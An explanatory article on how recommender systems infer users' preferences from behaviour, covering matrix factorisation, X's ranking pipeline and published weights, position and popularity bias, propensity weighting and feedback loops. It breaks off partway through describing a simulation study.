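# How accurately recommender systems infer what people want, what harm results, and whether human judgement helps

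## What is a preference profile, and where can human judgement enter?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos, news articles, songs or products, for each user of an online service. Shops, streaming services and social networks use these systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. YouTube alone receives over 20 million new videos on an average day. A person's preference profile is whatever record of their tastes a platform stores to choose items for them. Most of it comes from observing what the person does.

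A profile can be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. Whether human judgement could improve the result depends on where in the process a person steps in.

### One session on a short-video app

Suppose Ana opens Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta's public description, *Facebook Reels AI system*, describes how the software chooses what to show her. The software first gathers videos from accounts she follows, videos like those she has recently interacted with, and videos from accounts that resemble the ones she follows. A lightweight model cuts these down to between 10 and 100. Other models then predict how Ana would respond to each one, such as how long she would watch it and whether she would finish it, like it, skip it or hide it. The system turns these predictions into a score for each video and puts the highest score first.

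Her first video is a pasta recipe, which she watches to the end and sends to her sister. The second is a football clip, which she leaves after two seconds. The third is a report on a flood in the town where her parents live. She watches it twice and does not press "like".

Platforms log this kind of behaviour in fine detail. Meta's description of Instagram, *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, lists predictions of whether a user will watch less than three seconds of a video and whether she will watch more of it than 95% of the people who watched videos of the same length. TikTok uses what a user watched, finished, liked or skipped, along with her region, her language setting and her device's operating system. It also uses other people's behaviour, so if a stranger engaged with two videos that Ana engaged with, TikTok may predict that she will engage with a third one from the stranger's history.

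So Ana's next batch probably has more videos about pasta and floods, and fewer about football. She may be glad of the pasta, but nobody has asked her whether she wants more floods. The app then adds her reactions to the new batch to its record. This cycle, in which recommendations shape behaviour and the behaviour trains the next recommendations, is a feedback loop. The record is also incomplete because Ana can react only to videos that the app showed her and that she noticed, a distortion that researchers call exposure bias. If the app never offers her a gardening video, her history will hold no evidence of whether she likes them.

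A new user has no history. This is the cold-start problem, and it affects new videos as much as new people. TikTok (2023) said that its feed starts from the interests a new user expresses and adjusts from there. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, instead emphasise that TikTok begins by drawing inferences from signals such as how long newcomers watch particular videos. This leaves newcomers with less explicit control than on most social networks, where they begin by choosing whom to befriend or follow.

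### Signals, and how to read them

An implicit signal is behaviour that a platform treats as evidence of taste, such as Ana watching a recipe to the end or football for two seconds. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of taste, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a tap on "Not interested". Engagement is the industry's word for measured interactions with items, including clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares.

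The like button is hard to classify under these terms. *VK-LSVD* (2026), a large dataset of short-video viewing, classifies likes and dislikes as explicit feedback and watch time as implicit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics, classifies a like as engagement. It separates likes from the controls that users have over their feeds because a control directly affects what the feed shows, and because other people can see a like. Since likes are visible, someone may well like a cousin's video to support the cousin.

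Explicit signals of interest are scarce because most people watch without giving any. Watch time has therefore become the standard proxy for interest in short video, according to *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025). The paper warns that watch time also varies with things that have little to do with taste, including the video's length, its popularity and the viewer's habits.

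Even an accurate record of what people watch doesn't show why they watch it. *GISTBench* (2026) notes that people can skip a video because they are briefly uninterested, are tired of that kind of content, or find that it doesn't suit the moment. Someone who skips several cooking videos may still be keen on cooking. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, observes that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. Ana may have watched the flood report twice because it frightened her, or perhaps to check whether it was true, but the log entry would look the same if she enjoyed disaster footage.

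Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. A feed that learns from watch time uses revealed preferences. Much of the argument over recommender systems is about which kind to trust more when the two conflict.

### Labels that people can read, and numbers that they cannot

Platforms hold profiles in two forms. One is a set of readable topic labels, or inferred interests, such as "football". Instagram users can now see some of theirs. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page called Your Algorithm, which lists the topics the company thinks a person cares about and lets her ask for more or less of each. The page began with Reels in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026.

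The other form is a list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding or a vector. During training, the software adjusts the numbers until users who behave alike have similar lists. Each video also gets a list, and the system can estimate how well a video suits a person by comparing their lists. No single number stands for football or anything else we could name. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) points out that systems rarely show people these lists, and that seeing their own would give people little understanding or control.

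They proposed replacing the numbers that record a person's tastes with a short summary in ordinary language. The system would write the summary, the person would edit it, and the recommendations would be based only on the edited text. Researchers have since built versions of this idea. In the one that *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) re-tests, a user can delete a dislike that the software inferred wrongly, or add a taste for horror films.

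The demanding part of the proposal is that the labels alone determine the ranking. If a platform shows labels but also ranks by other signals, editing a label changes the feed only as far as the platform allows. Trattner reports that Facebook, which has accepted requests in users' own words since October 2026, combines those requests with its existing signals.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

A profile can be accurate in the sense that it predicts the user's next action. Most ranking relies on this kind of accuracy. TikTok, for example, defines a video's score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with it. Engineers can easily test such predictions by hiding part of a user's history from the model and checking whether it predicts the hidden part. If the system predicts that Ana will finish another flood report and she does, the prediction is correct regardless of how she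 felt while watching.

Accuracy can also mean describing a person's interests correctly. In an example invented by Radlinski and colleagues, a film fan dislikes *The Hangover* because of its drunken antics and *Saving Private Ryan* because violence generally puts her off. The software has both ratings right but wrongly concludes that she dislikes romantic comedies and films about the Second World War, when she in fact enjoys the more refined romantic comedies. *GISTBench* tests this kind of accuracy by checking whether a user's record supports the interests that a language model attributes to them. This check is useful, but a person could still reject a label that their record strongly supports.

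In its third meaning, accuracy means choosing what the person is glad to have seen. The usual way to find out is to ask them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats viewers' evaluations as the most direct expression of satisfaction, and collects them through a questionnaire on the playback screen. The answers correlated strongly with behaviour, so what people watch and what they are glad to have seen overlap a good deal, though not completely. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) cites work in which surveys picked up interest that watch time, likes and shares had missed, but adds that survey answers are few and come from a selected group of people. The wording of the question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, asks whether content makes people intend to come back to the platform, which is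 different from asking whether they enjoyed it.

Some measures fit more than one of these meanings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate, from one to five, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Each rating concerns the viewer's interests but applies to a single video. Measured against these ratings, the company's older rules of thumb were right 48.3% of the time when they marked a video as a true interest.

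Trattner gives an example in which the three meanings differ. A friend is awaiting test results for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read and watch everything about it. A system that shows you more of the same will predict your clicks very well, and you may be grateful for some of what it shows you. Then the results are reassuring and you move on, but the feed keeps showing you material about the illness because your profile has recorded a temporary worry as a lasting interest.

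### Where people can enter

Nobody at Facebook looked over Ana's feed before she saw it, because there is too much to review. YouTube says Shorts, its short-video service, gets over 200 billion views a day. Spending one second on each view would take about seven million reviewers working eight-hour days without a break. Giving each of the 20 million daily uploads a ten-second glance would take only about 7,000. Checking videos is a smaller job because a video is the same for everyone, while the system makes each ranking for one user at one moment and makes a new one as her behaviour changes.

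Staffing on large platforms reflects this. TikTok had 189 million monthly users and 3,738 moderators in the European Union in its report for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, or about one moderator for every 50,000 users. Automated tools made 94.1% of its removals without human review. Moderators decide whether a video may stay up or qualify for recommendation, but not whether it suits Ana.

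Human judgement therefore has to enter where one decision can serve many rankings, or where users do the work themselves. There are four such places.

In human curation, editors or other staff choose the items or set their order, as on the front page of a newspaper's website. Editors can also work with an algorithm, for instance by approving a pool of articles that the software then orders for each reader. An editor needs to judge an item only once, but usually knows nothing about the individual who will see it.

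**Staff who override the system.** An override is a staff member's decision to replace what the algorithm chose. The best-known case is "heating" at TikTok, which Forbes uncovered in 2023. According to the retelling in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*, employees could push a chosen video into feeds until it reached a set number of views. TikTok said that promoted content made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds in the United States, while an internal document put heated videos at 1 to 2% of all daily views. Both figures could be right, because the first counts videos and the second counts views, and a few heavily promoted videos can collect many views. Some employees broke company policy by heating their own or their spouses' accounts, so overrides can reflect the personal interests of staff as well as their taste.

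**Raters and survey respondents.** A quality rating is a human judgement of an item's worth that a platform uses in its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that Google pays raters to label search results and that Facebook has had professionals score posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain. Paid raters judge an item without regard to who is viewing it. Surveys instead ask viewers, usually a small random sample, whether a particular post was worth their time. A model then learns to predict how everyone else would have answered, and the platform adds these predictions to its ranking, so most of the answers it uses are predicted rather than given by people. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing this.

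**Users can correct their own profiles.** If Ana uses TikTok, she could long-press the flood report and choose "Not interested", filter out a keyword, or refresh her feed and start again. On Instagram she could remove a topic. She knows better than anyone why she watched the report, so in principle her correction is the best informed. But Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch such controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Trattner also warns that a system may rebuild an interest the user has explicitly rejected if it treats her instruction as just one more signal.

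People also set the rules and goals of the whole system. TikTok, for example, requires feeds to include videos by creators from the user's own region. Such choices affect every ranking, but they don't involve judging a particular video or a particular person's tastes.

### Two ways to test a feed

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two research methods. The first is the field experiment, in which researchers or the company itself change the service for a randomly chosen group of real users and compare them with users who kept the old version. Because the groups are random, a reliable difference between them shows what the change caused. Companies can run larger experiments than outsiders can in all but rare cases, and Meta tested its survey-based ranking on over 10 million people. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that tests before a launch typically last only one or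 two weeks, and that the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on their peers or the people who make the content. Effects on well-being or political polarisation are usually too small for a typical experiment to detect, and Cunningham and colleagues caution against treating a failure to detect them as proof that platforms have no influence on either.

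In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the feed serves them, so they need neither real users nor the platform's permission. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared accounts that left every video after three seconds with accounts whose viewing time depended on a chosen topic, such as the South China Sea dispute. Because the script fixes the behaviour, an audit can link a change in the feed to a change in watch time, although this one did not control for trending videos, time of day or region. Scripted accounts can show how a feed responds to a given pattern of viewing, but they have no tastes or moods. Only research on real users can show how many people watch in that pattern and whether the videos please or harm them.

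## How does a platform turn behaviour into a ranking?

A platform cannot run its most accurate model on every post each time someone opens the app, so the software works in stages. The code behind the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each one and turns those predictions into a score. The software that chose Ana's Reels goes through much the same stages.

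X is the best current case because outsiders can read much of its ranking code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company first released the code on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. X (2026) described the whole pipeline in the notes to its release of 15 May. On 13 August the company added the weights it uses to turn predictions into a score, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

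### What the log records

When a user opens the For You feed, X's software first loads her recent likes, replies, reposts and other engagements, along with the accounts and topics she follows and a record of the posts it has already served her. Shops log purchases and searches in much the same way.

The log doesn't record why a user clicked, so most systems treat a click as a success even when the user soon regrets it (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*).

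Before a model can learn from the log of users' behaviour, someone has to decide what each event counts as. Much of the early work predicted clicks. Shops also wanted to predict purchases, and video services turned to watch time, because a click reflects little more than a first impression. Some platforms count only the clicks that lead to sustained viewing. On a video-sharing platform with millions of users, Zou and colleagues relabelled events that suggested unwanted viewing, so that they no longer counted as plain interest in training. In randomised tests, the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%, though the researchers acknowledge that people also come back out of habit.

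### From events to lists of numbers

The classic way to turn such a log into a profile comes from *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008) by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, who were building a recommender for television shows and had no ratings. Their method is a form of collaborative filtering, so it uses only the record of who watched what, not information about the shows themselves.

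The viewing logs that Hu and colleagues used did not record dislikes. A viewer may not have watched a show because she hates it, has never heard of it, or was at work when it aired. But a model trained only on the shows people did watch would learn only from approval. Hu and colleagues therefore kept every pair of viewer and show in the calculation, and split each observation into two quantities.

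Call the observation r. It is the number of times that the user watched the item, so 0.7 means she watched 70% of it and 2 means she watched it twice. The preference, p, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence, c, is how much weight that guess deserves:

c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows with evidence, and a value of 40 worked well in their experiments. Applied to Ana's session on the short-video app, and supposing that the football clip lasted 40 seconds, the method gives these values:

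| What Ana did | r | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the flood report twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |
| Watched the pasta recipe to the end | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Left the football clip after two seconds | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| Never saw a gardening video | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the football row, two seconds of viewing count as a preference, but the low confidence limits its effect. Hu and colleagues note that a designer can also require a minimum amount of viewing before p becomes 1. The flood report gets the highest confidence of all, even if Ana watched it in alarm. A high c doesn't necessarily mean strong liking, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she quite likes every week.

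The next step is to find a vector for each user and each item. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results (the inner product) should give something close to p. If Ana's vector were (0.9, 0.2) and the recipe's were (1.0, 0.1), the prediction would be 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. Real vectors in this method typically have between 20 and 200 numbers. The software chooses them all so as to make this total as small as possible:

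Σᵤᵢ cᵤᵢ (pᵤᵢ − xᵤ·yᵢ)² + λ (Σᵤ ‖xᵤ‖² + Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²)

Here xᵤ is the vector of user u and yᵢ is the vector of item i. The first part takes the gap between the preference and the prediction for every pair, squares it and multiplies it by the confidence. A prediction that misses by 0.6 adds 0.36 to the total for the gardening video and 81 times as much, about 29, for the flood report. Errors on things Ana never watched therefore add little, which makes it possible to recommend any of them. The second part penalises large numbers in the vectors. Without it, the model could fit chance patterns in the log and predict badly on anything new. Engineers set the penalty's strength, λ, by testing different values on data held back from training.

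With every pair included, the total can have a few billion terms, so Hu and colleagues used a shortcut. An exact formula gives the best vector for each user when the item vectors are fixed, and a matching formula gives the best vector for each item when the user vectors are fixed. The software alternates between the two, usually for about ten rounds, and each step lowers the total. Since r is zero for nearly all pairs, the software can do most of the calculation once and reuse the result for every user. The system then recommends the available items with the highest predictions.

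This technique, matrix factorisation, also makes it possible to explain predictions. Hu and colleagues showed that each prediction is a sum over the things the user has watched, weighted by confidence and by similarity to the new item. A platform could tell Ana that a video on storm damage ranks where it does mostly because she watched the flood report. But the method cannot rank a video that nobody has watched, and it does not account for the order in which people watched things.

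### Finding a few thousand candidates

X gathers candidate posts from several sources, the most important being Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts with a two-tower model. One tower, a neural network, turns the user's features and engagement history into a vector, and the other turns each post into a vector of the same length. As in matrix factorisation, the inner product of the two vectors estimates how well the post suits the user, and Phoenix selects the posts with the highest values.

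Matrix factorisation solves for the vectors from the table of past behaviour, whereas a tower computes a vector from whatever inputs engineers give it, so a user's vector can shift within a session. If the inputs include facts about the post itself, a new post can also get a usable vector before anybody has reacted to it. A post's vector doesn't depend on who is looking, so the platform can compute it in advance, which makes the system fast.

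*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one person's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found that X's user vector combines recent interactions with a lasting component learned for each user. New behaviour should therefore change the pool of candidates without erasing the influence of earlier behaviour.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts whose authors or keywords she has muted. A few thousand candidates go on to the ranking model. A post that retrieval misses cannot appear in the feed, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly.

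### Predicting the next action

X's ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots. Just as a language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, a sequence model for recommendation learns to predict a user's next action from earlier ones. It can therefore pick up patterns that depend on order, such as a burst of interest that has already faded.

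X's model takes a user's engagement history and a batch of candidate posts, and estimates the probability of each action the user might take on each post. The company's notes from May list 15 such actions, from liking a post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at a post.

X's model scores each candidate post independently of the others, so a post gets the same score whichever other posts are in the batch. This lets X store the scores and reuse them, and a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored pool. But the model cannot account for repetition. It could score six flood reports highly, and a later step would have to correct for the repetition.

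Some companies have gone further towards the language-model design by giving each item a short series of codes, called a semantic ID, and training a model to produce the next item's codes as if they were words. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) contrasts this with the older method of retrieving and ranking items, but notes that the codes still refer to items in an existing pool.

*TGR* (2026), a report on the recommendation system of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes both approaches in live use. In two settings, Tencent replaced its ranker with a transformer that still gives every item its own score. It also runs models that generate recommendations from end to end, one of them with an added reasoning step. Tencent reports that all these designs passed online tests with real traffic, but outsiders cannot access the user logs behind such results. *RecoGEM* (2026), which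 describes a system for serving generative recommenders at scale, cites similar work at Meituan, another Chinese company.

### Where language models come in

X calls its ranker "Grok-based". When the first code came out, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, objected that Grok's role in ranking remained unclear. The notes from May partly explain it. The ranker uses the architecture of Grok-1, an older language model from the company xAI, which X adapted to work on engagement histories. A separate service, Grox, analyses the content of posts by sorting them into categories, detecting spam and checking them against X's rules.

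Such models can describe people's interests as well as read items. *OneBar* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and Zhejiang University, presents a model that writes search suggestions to go beneath a shopping video. The model combines the video's content with interests inferred from viewers' behaviour to produce a phrase that the viewer can tap. The phrase is in effect a readable guess about what she wants at that moment, and the platform can judge the guess by whether she taps it.

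Such a guess is much more limited than the editable profile that Radlinski and colleagues proposed. X's published system still uses vectors and predicted actions to turn behaviour into a ranking.

### Adding up the predictions

A list of probabilities doesn't yet put one post above another. For that, X uses a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions that X regards as good, such as replies, have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

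The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each action. Suppose an app predicts only three actions and must choose whether to show Ana a flood report or a pasta recipe first. A long watch and a like each have a weight of 1.

| | Long watch | Like | Hide | Score if a hide weighs −2 | Score if a hide weighs −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood report | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Pasta recipe | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

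At a weight of −2, the flood report scores 0.60 + 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.56 and comes first. At −10, it loses 0.30 instead of 0.06, and the recipe overtakes it. The two tie at −2.8. The company could also have put the recipe first by leaving the weight of a hide at −2 and raising the weight of a like above 1.25.

Both columns use the same predictions. Even if an app predicted every action perfectly, its owner would still have to decide how many likes offset one hide. Experiments can show which weights bring people back most often, but the company must first choose that as its goal.

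X's own weights have changed since August. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reads each release with the help of an AI model and listed the values in early December:

| Predicted action | August 2026 (Antipov) | Early December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
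| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a clarification to the code the next day. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. If Ana had a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the August weights would add 0.025 for the like and subtract about 0.012 for the report.

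Multiplying every weight by the same number would not change the order of these sums, so only the ratios between weights matter. Mick describes "Not interested" as carrying a larger penalty than before, which is true relative to the weight of a copied link. The penalty has shrunk relative to a like since August, from 86 times the weight of a like to just under 79, because the weight of a like rose faster than the penalty.

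### Who chooses the weights

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, one person's reading of the code that Twitter released in 2023, found that staff could change any weight without deploying new software. Unlike an override, a new weight reorders everyone's feed.

X recently raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people whom the user follows and who follow her back. A friend's post gains little if she is unlikely to reply to it, so the change favours conversation more than friendship. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that this is the only change X documented from start to finish. For the other weights, X mostly gives the values and the general point about rare actions, so readers have to guess what it hoped to achieve.

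Weights also give people a reason to write posts that exploit them. By December, X was labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its description of the labels, such posts get no credit for the predicted reactions. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because the last switch in the chain is missing from the public code, but he thinks it probably is.

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its ranking weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The formula boosted paying subscribers' scores, but the institute explained that their reach could have grown less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, so the formula reveals less than it seems to. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research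 centre at New York University, called the release highly redacted and incomplete.

The August 2026 code is much fuller and includes the programs that train the model. But it comes with synthetic data instead of real histories, so readers cannot work out how much a weight of 20 on copied links changes an actual feed. Readers also cannot confirm from the code that X's servers run it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported in July that Musk had promised to invite outside reviewers to check this.

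It may be harder to find out which behaviours count for more when a model generates recommendations directly. Tang and colleagues trained an order of preference among user behaviours into Kuaishou's model, which removed the need for a separate model to score its suggestions. Somebody still had to choose that order, but the choice is now part of the training, and there may be no short table of weights for an outsider to read.

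### The final order

Many hand-set numbers still act on the output of X's model, although X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That claim may fairly describe how the model learns what is relevant.

The first adjustment squeezes posts with negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts. Another prevents one author from filling the feed. An author's highest-ranked post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and the share never falls below 25%. If the imaginary app used the same rule, and two posts by the same cook ranked higher, the pasta recipe's score would drop from 0.50 to about 0.22 and the flood report would rank above it.

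Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts she follows. The last step reorders the top 150 or so posts to reduce the number of similar ones. A single setting, 0.65 in August, determines how much weight a high score has relative to variety.

X then selects 50 posts and shows 35. The spare 15 allow for removals by safety checks, which run after the ranking. These checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which face 26 extra rules. A filter that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and X accepts that mistake more readily for these posts. Finally, the software can move posts again so that advertisements appear only beside suitable content.

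### Making room for the unfamiliar

A system that always showed the items with the highest predictions would rarely learn about any others. Platforms therefore give some places in the ranking to items whose appeal they don't yet know. Engineers call this exploration, and it is also one of the few remedies for exposure bias.

In August X reserved one such place. Its software could lift a single post to around the 15th or 16th position if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. The code also contained a more refined method, called a multi-armed bandit, which was switched off at the time. For each new post, it draws a plausible like rate at random from a range that reflects the evidence so far, then picks the post with the highest draw. A post with two likes from ten views has the same observed rate as one with 200 likes from 1,000, but its true rate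 is far less certain. Draws for the post with ten views therefore vary more, so it sometimes wins a place and the system can collect more evidence about its true rate.

Mick reports that by December the limit on followers had risen to 50,000, early likes helped decide which post got the place, and X tested such posts only on people who read the language they were written in.

All this tests new posts and little-known authors. It is much less suited to testing whether a user has an interest that her history doesn't show, because the software can only lift posts that are already in the pool of candidates, and Phoenix fills much of that pool with posts that match the user's vector. If Ana's history is full of posts about pasta and has none about gardening, the place for something new will probably go to a cook she hasn't heard of.

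## What distorts the behavioural record, and what do accuracy scores miss?

A feed shows few unfamiliar items, so nearly everything a platform learns about Ana comes from videos its ranking already favoured. The log of her behaviour reflects her tastes, but also earlier rankings, the layout of the screen and accidents. Engineers test their models on the same log, so a model can score well by reproducing these distortions.

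### What people had a chance to click

Exposure bias has two sources, which Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) name separately in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*. Presentation bias arises because people can click only on what the system shows them, and position bias arises because they are more likely to click on higher-ranked items.

Eye tracking shows how unevenly people can look at a screen of recommendations. In *Riding the Carousel* (2025), de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 87 people choosing films on screens modelled on Netflix's homepage. People tended to look first at the top left. Their first glance almost never fell on the fourth or fifth poster in the top two rows, or anywhere in the third row, although all of these were in view. Each row began with its most popular film, which may partly explain why people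 looked left first, but not why they looked at the top first, because the researchers shuffled the genres from screen to screen.

Behaviour follows a similar pattern. On a platform for short-term jobs, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark a job as a favourite when it was in the sixteenth position than when it was in the first. The platform had not randomised the order, so some of that difference may be because better jobs were listed higher.

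Researchers often describe the decline with a simple formula, which *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) also uses:

chance of noticing position k ∝ k^(−β)

A larger β means a steeper decline. If β is 0.8, people notice the tenth position about 16% as often as the first.

### Popularity, length and other distortions

Suppose people like two songs equally and play each one 10% of the times they see it. If an app shows one song 1,000 times and the other 100 times, it will log 100 plays of the first and 10 of the second. A model that learns from these totals will rank the first song higher and show it even more. This is popularity bias, in which a few items get most of the recommendations.

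People also bias the data through their own choices. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recommendations as Treatments* that people usually watch and rate films they like, so low opinions are underrepresented in the data.

Watch time favours long videos. If Ana gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute, she has still watched it for three times as long as a 20-second clip she finished. Measuring the share of each video she watched favours short videos instead, because they are easier to finish. Comparing her watch time with that of other viewers on videos of the same length, as Instagram does, reduces both problems.

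Shared accounts merge several people into one user. A family's log may contain a parent's thrillers and a child's cartoons, and a single list of numbers fitted to both may suit neither. Old data causes a different error. Someone who bought a cot two years ago probably doesn't need another, but the purchase still counts as evidence of interest. A platform can give less weight to old behaviour, but it loses track of lasting interests that people act on only occasionally.

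People answer even a direct question differently on different days, because their moods change and they use rating scales loosely. If Ana's ratings of the same film swing half a star above or below her usual opinion, a model that predicts her usual opinion exactly will still miss each rating by half a star. Said, Pera and Ekstrand add in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that star ratings show only the order of a viewer's preferences. The step from two stars to three may not mean as much to a viewer as the step from four to five, yet common error measures treat the steps as equal.

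### Correcting for what people noticed

Position bias has a well-known remedy, called inverse propensity weighting. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied it to search results. They start from a simple model of a click:

P(click) = P(person notices the slot) × P(person clicks, having noticed)

The second factor is the one that reflects taste. To recover it, the method divides each click by the probability that the person noticed the slot, which is called the propensity. For an item with N showings, the corrected rate is:

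corrected rate = (1/N) Σ cᵢ / pᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if showing i led to a click and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the propensity of the slot. The correction can reverse a ranking:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 20 |
| Chance that people notice the slot | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Raw click rate | 5% | 2% |
| Weighted clicks | 50 / 0.5 = 100 | 20 / 0.1 = 200 |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 20% |

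Item A looked better than item B because five times as many people noticed it. But people who noticed B were twice as likely to click as people who noticed A.

Weighting by propensity can also correct a test of predicted ratings. Schnabel and colleagues took a film dataset in which they knew every rating and revealed about 5% of the ratings, including few low ones, as in real data. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films. Another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films, a much smaller error. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Weighting by propensity recovered both true values. But the researchers had set the propensities themselves, and a platform usually has to estimate them.

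The correction for clicks assumes, not quite correctly, that the chance of noticing an item depends only on its slot, and that people who notice an item judge it the same way in any slot. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, note that clicks also depend on the neighbouring items and on people's trust that the system puts good results first. The correction also requires accurate propensities. If people actually noticed B's slot a fifth of the time, B's corrected rate would be 10% and the two items would tie.

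Platforms can estimate propensities by showing the same item in different positions. If an item gets clicks from 8% of viewers in the first slot and 2% in the fifth, people presumably notice the fifth slot a quarter as often. Joachims and colleagues moved search results to the top at random in a small pilot experiment, while Hager and colleagues used cases in which the Chinese search engine Baidu had already shown the same result at different ranks. Inferring attention from clicks alone is riskier. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez, 2026) found that, for rows of recommendations like Netflix's, a model can fit the clicks well and still misdescribe what people looked at.

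The method becomes unstable when propensities are small, because a few clicks then have a very large effect on the estimate. One extra click raises A's corrected rate by 0.2 percentage points and B's by 1 point. In a slot that people notice once in a hundred showings, it would add 10 points. Schnabel and colleagues also tested a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which often gives steadier estimates but adds a small bias. If the propensity is zero, weighting can't help, because there are no clicks to reweight.

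Evidence from real services on correcting for position bias is mixed. Joachims and colleagues found that their method substantially improved results on a working search engine, and Aslanyan and Porwal found gains in tests on past eBay data. Hager and colleagues tested corrections on samples from a Baidu dataset of more than 1.2 billion search sessions. The corrections reliably improved click prediction but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts' relevance labels, though the experts may have wanted different results than users did.

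### How a feedback loop compounds the errors

If a model overrates an item, it gives the item a better slot, more people notice and click on it, and those clicks make the rating look correct. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes simulations in which such loops made popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation in which the system's estimate of users' tastes also drifted over time.

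In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a community of 100 users so that they would know how much each item was worth to each user, information no platform has. At each step, every user chose one item, guided by an imperfect estimate of its value and by its position in the list, and ten new items arrived. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that used the true values.

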